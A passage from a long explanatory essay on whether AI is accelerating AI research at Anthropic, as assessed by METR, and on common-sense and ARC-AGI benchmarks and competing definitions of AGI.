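| GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 3 to 12 hours | 18 | 4.0 |

Between the top row and the bottom row, progress became about fifty times faster in hours and about twice as fast in doublings. Both calculations are correct. Hours make any exponential look like an acceleration, which is why METR plots its graph on a logarithmic scale. But nothing guarantees that going from 4 minutes to 8 is as big a step in ability as going from 4 hours to 8. If longer tasks mostly repeat the skills that shorter ones need, later doublings might be easier. (The bottom row is also uncertain. With a horizon of 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 the pace would be 1.5 doublings a year, and with 66 hours it would be almost 9.)

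The same holds for the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI could have set its two reference models at 0 and 100 instead of 130 and 150, and any claim that the rate of progress doubled would still hold, just as a rate of warming that doubles in Celsius also doubles in Fahrenheit. But stretching one end of the scale more than the other would change the measured speedup. The distances on the scale depend on the curve assumed between capability and score, so a different curve would change them.

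The points can be interpreted by converting them into compute. In Cunningham and colleagues' calculation of the loop's strength, tripling either training compute or software efficiency adds about 7 points. Gaining 15 points a year is therefore equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 10 every year with the same software, and gaining 30 points a year is equivalent to multiplying it by about 100. Progress that is "twice as fast" on the index thus squares the annual compute multiplier, but the index can't be used to tell whether it means twice as much useful work.

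### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Public scores leave out models that companies use internally before release or never release. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal data. On November 5, METR published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed outside study of whether AI is speeding up research at a leading company.

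*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces METR's list of what METR could see. The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, quantities of code and internal surveys. METR's researchers also held about 15 interviews with key staff and met often with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

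The main public evidence for a speedup comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the company made about as much progress on the index in one year as in the previous two. The data include three unreleased models, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training the last of them in September or October.

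Most of the METR staff who worked on the project concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They had thought a clear acceleration unlikely because research has diminishing returns and depends on compute, so some other input would have to grow remarkably fast. Their conclusion is somewhat more credible because they hadn't expected it.

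METR is confident that training compute didn't cause the change. Anthropic uses more of it every year, but steady growth in compute produces a steady pace of progress, so compute would have had to grow faster than before to explain an acceleration. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain how long it has lasted. METR thinks such causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

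METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be only 1.2 times as fast without AI, so using AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7. People still direct the work, and staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them and much less by contributing on its own. METR saw signs, however, that autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

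METR also looked for obstacles that might stop progress in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or of compute for experiments, and found no significant ones. It isn't confident in this finding, because its view of the obstacles changed several times as new information came in.

### How much faster would researchers have to work?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) checks the 80 percent figure by working through, step by step, what it implies for individual researchers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and hasn't seen the unredacted version.

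AI progress comes from more training compute and better software. Suppose each used to contribute half. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress, since ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2. If researchers and compute for experiments matter equally, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, the pace of software improvement rises with the square root of the researchers' speed, so they must work nine times as fast to triple it.

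Cotra allows for other assumptions and gets four to nine times. She then raises her estimate to about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries faster. The table applies the simple version of this calculation to several gains people have reported for their own work.

| Reported gain | Who reported it | Implied overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | Technical workers surveyed by METR, about March 2026 | 1.2× |
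| 4× | Anthropic's engineers, with Claude Mythos Preview | 1.5× |
| 6× | Anthropic's staff, with Claude Mythos 5 | 1.7× |
| 12× | Anthropic's staff, with the best internal model | 2.2× |

The last row agrees well with METR's estimate of the overall acceleration, as Cotra notes. But METR treats the twelvefold figure as very weak evidence, because people gave their answers with little effort in informal polls on Slack, the company's chat service. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also objects that a gain for individuals isn't the same as a gain for the whole company.

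METR has distrusted such answers for some time. In its own survey of technical workers (METR, 2026), its staff reported smaller gains than any other group. METR suspects this is because they had in mind earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

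The amount of code produced is a less subjective measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that, under standard economic models, this implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. For instance, if coding accounts for a third of research and the elasticity is again 1, eight times as much coding doubles the output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, but AI may just write longer programs. He says that others at METR disagree with him.

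These reports don't establish how much AI contributes. If staff overstate their gains by a factor of two, the simple calculation still gives an overall pace of 1.7. But if the real gain is close to twofold, AI explains only about a fifth of a doubling, and something else must have caused the rest.

### What outsiders can't check

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the figure of 80 percent. It told METR it wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. It also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor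 Anthropic's are sure how to combine it.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. He says many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defends them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

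Anthropic has incentives both to overstate and to understate the speedup. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might like to hear that its research is accelerating. But its safety policy commits it to stricter security and monitoring by the time AI has doubled the pace of progress, which gives it a reason to report a smaller speedup than that.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI made its research much faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research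 group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its staff agree that the models of July posed little risk of catastrophe but think it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's later estimates were higher. According to thezvi, the company put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document it published with the model in September. In October, it gave a figure of 1.7 in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR explains that its own figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. All three numbers come from one company's index at different stages, so they don't independently confirm one another. They mainly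 show how much a few additional models can change the result.

### A steeper line or a jump?

The AECI trend since October 2025 rests on a single year, so one or two unusual models can affect it a lot, and Claude Mythos Preview was unusual. Suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year and one exceptionally large model adds 6 more. The index then gains 21 points that year, 1.4 times its normal pace, even if the underlying research has not changed.

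Benjamin Todd considered such explanations in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written before METR's study. He suggested that the strong results of Claude Mythos Preview might be a fluke, especially since Anthropic had been lagging on Epoch AI's index and might just have caught up. Anthropic might also have increased its training compute by an unusual amount, which would bring future progress forward without raising the long-run pace. The model cost about five times as much to use, so it was probably about five times as large.

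Internal data available to METR rules out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the steeper trend, and unreleased models continue that trend after Claude Mythos Preview. According to thezvi, the public models alone could still fit a single jump with the same pace of progress before and after it, but the internal models don't.

Progress may have both jumped and sped up. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a user of the forum LessWrong redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that it also fits a jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one. The user doubts that AI alone caused the acceleration and warns that METR's trend lines suggest the conclusion more strongly than the bare points do. The 1.63 figure is well within METR's own range of 1.3 to 3, so the disagreement is about the size of the acceleration, which data from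 so few models can't settle.

The acceleration is a ratio of growth rates, so it depends as much on the period before October 2025 as on the period after. By dprkay's reading of METR's graph, AECI now rises by about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before. METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If its normal pace were 20 points a year, the acceleration would be 1.45 instead of 1.9. The confidence interval doesn't cover this kind of error. Thomas notes in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that the estimate varies even more widely with the choice of method.

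The index also consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check. Models might be improving twice as fast at these and no faster at work that is hard to specify. METR lists this among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. It also lists reasons it may have underestimated it: some growth rates seem to have risen further very recently, automation is still spreading to more research tasks, and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects.

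A doubling of the pace is also different from runaway growth. If AECI now follows a new straight line, Anthropic has moved to a faster steady rate, much as the whole field did in 2024. A self-sustaining feedback loop would make the line bend upwards year after year. One year of data isn't enough to tell which is happening, particularly if the acceleration built up gradually during that year.

### Anthropic and the rest of the field

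Epoch AI's public index shows no matching acceleration. Its top score has risen by 14 to 16 points a year since 2024, at about the same pace in the last twelve months as in the twelve before. This doesn't contradict METR. The public index leaves out Anthropic's unreleased models, and it tracks the best model from any company. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the top score until it catches up. AECI also combines a different set of benchmarks, so a point on one index may not equal a point on the other.

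But if METR is right, the two rates can't stay this different for long. Suppose that their points are roughly comparable and that Anthropic really gains 29 points a year while the record gains 15. Twelve months after Anthropic caught up with its best rival, its models would be about a year of ordinary progress ahead. When it releases those models, the public record should rise clearly above its old trend, and sooner if other companies are speeding up in the same way. If the record is still rising by about 15 points a year at the end of 2027, either the acceleration at Anthropic was temporary or much of it was catching up.

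## Do current systems lack common sense?

A capability index can rise quickly even if every model on it lacks some ability that its benchmarks don't measure. For most of AI's history, researchers thought AI systems were most likely to lack common-sense reasoning, the ability to draw the inferences about objects, people and situations that nearly every adult makes without effort.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, published "Programs with Common Sense" in 1959. Researchers soon wrote programs that proved theorems and played respectable chess, but they could not give them everyday knowledge. This knowledge is vast, and people seldom write it down because their readers already know, for example, that a tipped glass spills. Yet almost any sentence is hard to interpret without it. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started a project called Cyc to enter this knowledge by hand. His team wrote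 millions of facts and rules over the following decades without producing a program that understood ordinary life as well as a child does.

### A test made of pronouns

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, named after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by only a word or two, with a pronoun that refers to something different in each. Levesque's best-known schema begins "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too" and ends with either "large" or "small".

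"It" means the trophy if the last word is "large" and the suitcase if the last word is "small". Both sentences have the same grammar, so to tell which is meant, the reader has to know that a thing fits into a container only if it is smaller than the space inside. People apply this knowledge so quickly that they rarely notice the pronoun is ambiguous.

Pairing the sentences guards against simple shortcuts. A program that always chooses the nearest noun gets one sentence in each pair right and the other wrong. Testers randomly choose one sentence from each pair, so any strategy that ignores the changed word scores 50 percent on average. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) collects several studies of human readers, most of whom scored between 90 and 96 percent.

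Levesque also excluded sentences with easier clues. For example, "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", with "carcinogenic" as the alternate word, doesn't qualify because pills can't be pregnant. Good schemas were hard to write. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote most of them, at a rate of about three an hour.

For several years the test seemed too hard for computer programs. In the only contest, held in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58 percent on a set of related pronoun problems. Researchers then trained language models, first on large amounts of text and then on pronoun problems. The best accuracy on the standard 273 sentences reached 72.5 percent in May 2019 and 90.1 percent that November.

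Kocijan and colleagues conclude that the test had failed, rather than that machines had acquired common sense. Their view carries some weight because the group includes Vid Kocijan, who led the work behind the 72.5 percent result, and Davis, Gary Marcus and Leora Morgenstern, all long-standing critics or designers of such tests. They point out that a model trained to resolve pronouns may apply the fact that small things fit into large containers only to that task, and not to planning how to pack a van. Models that chose the right noun also often failed to pick the correct explanation for their choice. Douglas Hofstadter had already warned Davis in a 2011 email that the challenge would inspire clever brute-force techniques without any understanding.

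Word association is indeed enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences, as when a storm damages a roof and the owner must get "it" repaired. But a program that solved those 37 and guessed on the rest would score only about 57 percent, so the easy sentences can't explain a score of 90 percent. The objection about special training is also weaker now. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 88 percent in 2020 without special training on pronoun problems, although Davis had published the sentences on the web and GPT-3's training data probably included some of them.

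The models had therefore learned something about trophies and suitcases from text. Kocijan and colleagues think such models could probably also solve schemas on subjects the collection leaves out. Their stronger point is that nobody had shown that resolving pronouns requires common sense in general. Levesque and his colleagues had assumed that it does because people seem to use common sense to resolve them.

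### Harder tests with faulty questions

Researchers responded with larger tests. For WinoGrande, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues paid online workers to write about 44,000 sentences in the style of Winograd schemas. They trained many simple programs on these sentences and repeatedly discarded the sentences that most of the programs solved, until about 12,000 were left.

The filter often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56 percent of the remaining sentences have no partner and so lack the protection of pairing. Some are also badly written. In one, the reader must decide whether a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because the tables or the tablecloths were square, but the sentence has already described the tablecloths as square. A model called UNICORN soon scored 91.2 percent, compared with 94 percent for people.

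In HellaSwag, a benchmark published in 2019, the test-taker chooses the most plausible continuation of a short text. People scored over 95 percent, while the best models at the time scored below 48. By 2023 GPT-4 had also reached 95 percent. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) reports that HellaSwag contains numerous typos, ungrammatical sentences, misleading prompts and questions with more than one equally good answer. Surge AI's *HellaSwag or HellaBad* reports errors in 36 percent of 300 random questions, though Surge AI sells data labelling and has an interest in finding bad data. Many of these errors are harmless typos. But if two continuations are equally sensible, a model that reliably chooses the official one must be relying on something other than common sense.

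Other researchers kept the questions but changed their form. For *HellaSwag-Pro*, Li, Li and colleagues built 11,200 test cases from seven kinds of variation and found that some of the variations lead models to wrong answers. Davis, who has collected more than 150 common-sense benchmarks, argued in a 2023 survey that many are flawed and that they leave large parts of common sense untested. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues doubt that any large set of short questions of a single type can adequately test common sense. They suggest longer tasks, such as reading a document and answering questions about it in one's own words, although these tasks are harder to mark.

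### What Mitchell and Marcus claim

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks people understand situations through concepts and mental models that they can apply to new cases after very few examples. In her 2021 paper "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think", she calls it a fallacy to treat every success on a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. She wants researchers to test AI the way psychologists test infants and animals, with many variations of each task and checks on how the subject arrived at its answer.

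In 2025 she and several colleagues applied this to ConceptARC, a set of visual puzzles built around simple concepts such as "inside" and "above". They asked reasoning models to solve each puzzle and state the rule they had used. With the puzzles in text form, the best models matched human accuracy. But their rules relied on superficial features of the grids more often than people's rules did, which accuracy scores alone would not have shown.

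Marcus makes a more specific claim about the technology. He has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise well to cases similar to their training data but fail on cases outside it. He expects reliable common sense to require explicit models of the world and the kind of symbolic rules that conventional programs use. Mitchell's view is compatible with a future language model passing her tests, but Marcus would have to abandon much of his view if a language model reasoned reliably in truly unfamiliar situations without explicit world models or symbolic rules.

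### School arithmetic with an extra sentence

Researchers at Apple produced two of the experiments that sceptics cite most often. The first, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues, took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school arithmetic, and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. A system that understands a problem should do equally well on every version. Most models' average scores fell, although the best models' scores barely changed.

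Accuracy fell much more when the researchers made a second change, adding a sentence that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis and gave 185. Accuracy fell by as much as 65 percentage points. For o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, it fell by 17.5 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

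Desi Ivanova, a statistician at Oxford, and two colleagues published a rebuttal, mainly of the first result. They noted that the new versions often contain larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder, and that much of the variation between versions could be chance. A model that gets 90 percent of such problems right in the long run will typically score between 84 and 96 on a set of 100.

Chance can't explain a drop of 65 points, or even 17.5. But Mirzadeh and colleagues had no human comparison group, and people make similar mistakes. In a French study from around 1980, researchers told primary school pupils how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked for the captain's age. Most pupils combined the numbers to get an answer. They had learned that a school problem normally contains only the numbers needed to solve it, and language models may have learned the same.

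The experiment shows that the models of 2024 were easy to distract, a real weakness in any system meant to work unsupervised. It doesn't show that they couldn't reason at all, and that conclusion fits later models poorly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem. The model could still get the kiwi problem wrong occasionally, but it had no existing proof of the conjecture to copy.

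### Puzzles that grow longer

The second Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, tests models on puzzles that can be made harder one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves and ten take 1,023.

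Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models, such as DeepSeek's R1, with otherwise similar models that answer directly, such as DeepSeek's V3. On easy puzzles, the direct models did as well or better and used less text. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds fell to zero accuracy on hard ones. Giving a model the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Marcus considered this a severe blow because Herbert Simon and his colleagues had written programs that solved the same puzzle in the 1950s.

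*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) appeared within days. Its human author, Alex Lawsen, credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing and later described it as a joke paper, but some of its objections are sound. In one puzzle, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat. The larger versions have no solution, yet the researchers marked models wrong for not finding one. The longest Tower of Hanoi solutions also ran into limits on how much text a model can produce. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that prints the moves, they could handle 15 disks.

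Even without such a limit, a longer answer is more likely to contain an error. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time. It would solve the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, in about 77 percent of attempts, and the ten-disk puzzle in about 36 percent. With twelve disks and 4,095 moves, it would succeed less than 2 percent of the time, even though it is no worse at choosing each move.

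Later work supports this explanation. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without error. They gave a small language model the strategy, asked it for one move at a time and had several copies vote on each move. The model could follow the procedure, and the surrounding program kept its occasional errors from accumulating.

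But these objections do not apply to one of Shojaee and colleagues' results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31 moves but failed a solvable river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. The most likely reason is that the Tower of Hanoi appears in many textbooks, while that version of the river crossing is rare. The models of early 2025 could reason, but how well they reasoned depended heavily on how familiar the problem was.

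### Melting ice and impossible videos

Trick questions about everyday situations test common sense more directly than puzzles with disks. The best-known set is SimpleBench, by the maker of the YouTube channel AI Explained. In one question, someone puts ice cubes into a hot frying pan over several minutes, and the test-taker must say how many whole cubes are left at the end. The question looks like arithmetic, but the answer is zero because the ice has melted. A small group of people averaged 83.7 percent on the test. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7 percent in 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4 percent by November 2025, so most of the gap closed within about a year.

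Models were much further behind on video in 2025. Meta's researchers built a test, IntPhys 2, from pairs of videos in which an object either behaves normally or does something impossible, such as vanishing behind a screen. People almost always told the two apart, while most models did no better than chance. The models tested are now well over a year old, which is a long time in this field. Still, progress on text may not carry over to video, because people learn how objects behave by watching and handling them, while most language models learn it mainly from descriptions.

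### Games without instructions

Most of these tests depend on everyday knowledge, which a model can absorb from enough text. The ARC-AGI series relies on as little of this knowledge as possible. François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the first version in 2019, sees intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently, not the skills one already has. The puzzles contain no language and assume only basic notions such as objects and counting. They test whether a system can make sense of an unfamiliar situation, but not whether it knows everyday facts such as what happens to ice in a pan.

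In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97 and 98 percent on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. When ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, language models without reasoning training scored zero and reasoning systems only a few percent. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the tests, said the missing abilities do not emerge spontaneously from scaling up. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

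ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with short games without instructions. The player must experiment to learn what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all 135 games. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the best AI score at launch was 0.50 percent, by Claude Opus 4.6.

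These two figures exaggerate the gap because they measure different things. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, an AI system's score on each level is the human baseline's number of actions divided by the system's own, squared and capped at 100 percent. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that needs 20 scores 25 percent, and one that needs 100 scores 1 percent. The baseline at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 percent by this measure on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but a typical player must score well below 100 percent on a scale set by the second-best.

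Scores stayed under 1 percent for the next models, then rose to 7.8 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol in early July, 30.2 percent with Claude Opus 5 two weeks later, and 62.7 percent with GPT-6 Astra at the start of September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a second score for Astra, 99.9 percent. The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. With the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its earlier private reasoning, and the software condenses long histories instead of cutting them off.

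Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, gives the software too much credit for the higher score. The adapter contains no information about the games, and it lets the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next, as a human player does. By contrast, a harness with game-specific information, which researchers had built by hand for one game, brought Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1 percent on that game but left it at zero on an unfamiliar one. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet makes the same distinction, accepting general settings that every customer can use and rejecting anything custom-made for the benchmark.

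With the adapter, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more trial and error than people even when they succeeded, and says this prediction failed. Astra recorded the rules of each game in a compact algebraic shorthand it invented as it went along. Marcus could take this as support for his view that reasoning needs symbols, although nobody had to build the symbols in.

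Later models have done as well or better. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Gemini 4 Argon at 97.5 percent in October, followed in November by Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7 percent and GPT-6.2 at 100 percent. The list doesn't include the harness used, but its GPT-6 score is the one obtained with the adapter, so the newer scores are probably not comparable with 62.7. ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but not AGI, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most situations in life.

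### Many gaps or one weakness?

On an optimistic reading of this history, each failure was a specific gap that developers filled, not a lasting limit of the technology. AI systems have solved or nearly solved every text-based test described here, and they now solve new tests faster. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 less than a year and a half, and ARC-AGI-3 around six months.

Sceptics see the same history as a series of patches, in which developers learn a test's format, train on similar material and raise the score, but the general weakness reappears in the next test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it did on ARC-AGI-3, and it scored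 below its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic did.

ARC Prize's own list contains some evidence for the sceptics too.

| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
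| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small score almost equally on the two older tests, but on the third, one scores 28 times as high as the other. If the older tests measured a general ability to handle unfamiliar problems, the scores on the third should be much closer. Different harnesses might account for part of the gap, but in ARC Prize's runs with Astra, changing the harness never raised the score more than sixfold. Exploring a game may also require skills, such as keeping track of a long series of moves, that smaller models lack for other reasons.

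The low scores at launch are weaker evidence of a general limitation than they seem. ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI systems, so each new version of its benchmark will start with low scores as long as such tasks exist. Those scores show that some weakness remains, but not how large it is. Chollet has proposed a stricter criterion, under which AGI will have arrived once nobody can come up with such tasks. By the time GPT-6.2 scored 100 percent, ARC Prize was already working on what its next benchmark should test.

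To separate the two readings, researchers would need a test that developers can't prepare for and that doesn't single out the failures of current models. They could draw everyday problems at random from many areas of life, keep the format secret, and give the same problems to ordinary people under the same conditions. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* already does part of this by hiding which game its puzzles come from. Each year, the researchers would write new problems in a new format and record how each model does on its first attempt. If specific gaps are the whole problem, models' first-attempt scores should get closer to people's from year to year. If there is a general weakness, models should trail people by a similar margin on each new format and catch up only after developers have seen it.

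Early results from small private tests conflict. In April, a blogger wrote a text adventure as a personal benchmark, and reports in *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* that Opus 5 was the first model to solve it. This suggests real progress on a puzzle that no developer had trained for. On Witness, however, Opus 5 only tied with two rivals. Both tests predate GPT-6 Astra. Running the latest models on Witness, or on a similar new test, would be more informative than another perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

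## How far are current systems from human-level general intelligence?

Common sense is only one part of general intelligence, and people who have assessed the newest models disagree widely about their overall ability. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, the company's Greg Brockman declared that AGI had arrived, according to Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its public launch and called it "almost" AGI in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. Epoch AI tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on work its own staff do, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

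These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because people mean different things by AGI.

### What counts as AGI?

François Chollet judges a system by how efficiently it learns, not by its skills, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or build it in by hand. In a post quoted by Noahpinion, he calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". On this view, there is a best possible learner, and gains shrink as a system approaches it. Chollet doesn't count even near-perfect scores on his ARC-AGI puzzles as AGI while people can still invent tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI.

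*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as an AI that has at least the range of mental abilities of a well-educated adult and is at least as good at each. More than thirty people wrote the paper, including Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, who disagree about much else. They took ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points, from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from over a century of test results by working out which abilities vary together. To measure these abilities in AI, they adapted the tests that psychologists give to people.

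| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, but none of the gain came from memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. Both models scored 0 out of 4 for avoiding hallucinations, which are confident false statements.

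Adding the scores lets strength in mathematics make up for missing memory. Multiplying them, as in a geometric mean, would give GPT-5 a score of zero. Neither method is obviously right, since a brilliant mathematician who forgot each day by the next morning could still prove theorems but would struggle in most jobs.

The 57 percent score is also more than a year old, and some of the gaps it records have probably narrowed. For example, GPT-5 scored zero on "adaptation", the ability to infer a hidden rule from feedback on guesses. The games in ARC-AGI-3 require something similar, and GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of them.

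OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about the future of AI, sets a harder test, requiring AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could meet OpenAI's definition while still failing at many kinds of work, but it would fail the institute's test if it fell short in even one of these occupations.

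A system could meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition and still fail both economic tests, because they deliberately leave out specialised professional skills. They also warn that their score doesn't directly predict automation. Mollick's standard is lower than the institute's in another way. It requires AI to match most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He notes that this excludes most whole jobs, which also involve dealing with other people and the physical world.

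### Can AI do freelance work?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests the economic definitions more directly than most benchmarks do. It contains 240 projects, most of them from freelancers who sold samples of their past work. Each project includes the client's brief, the files needed to do the job and the result a professional delivered. The projects include animated advertisements, floor plans, product designs and data analysis. They took professionals a mean of 29 hours and a median of 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

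Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's result by comparing it with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI does at least as well as the professional.

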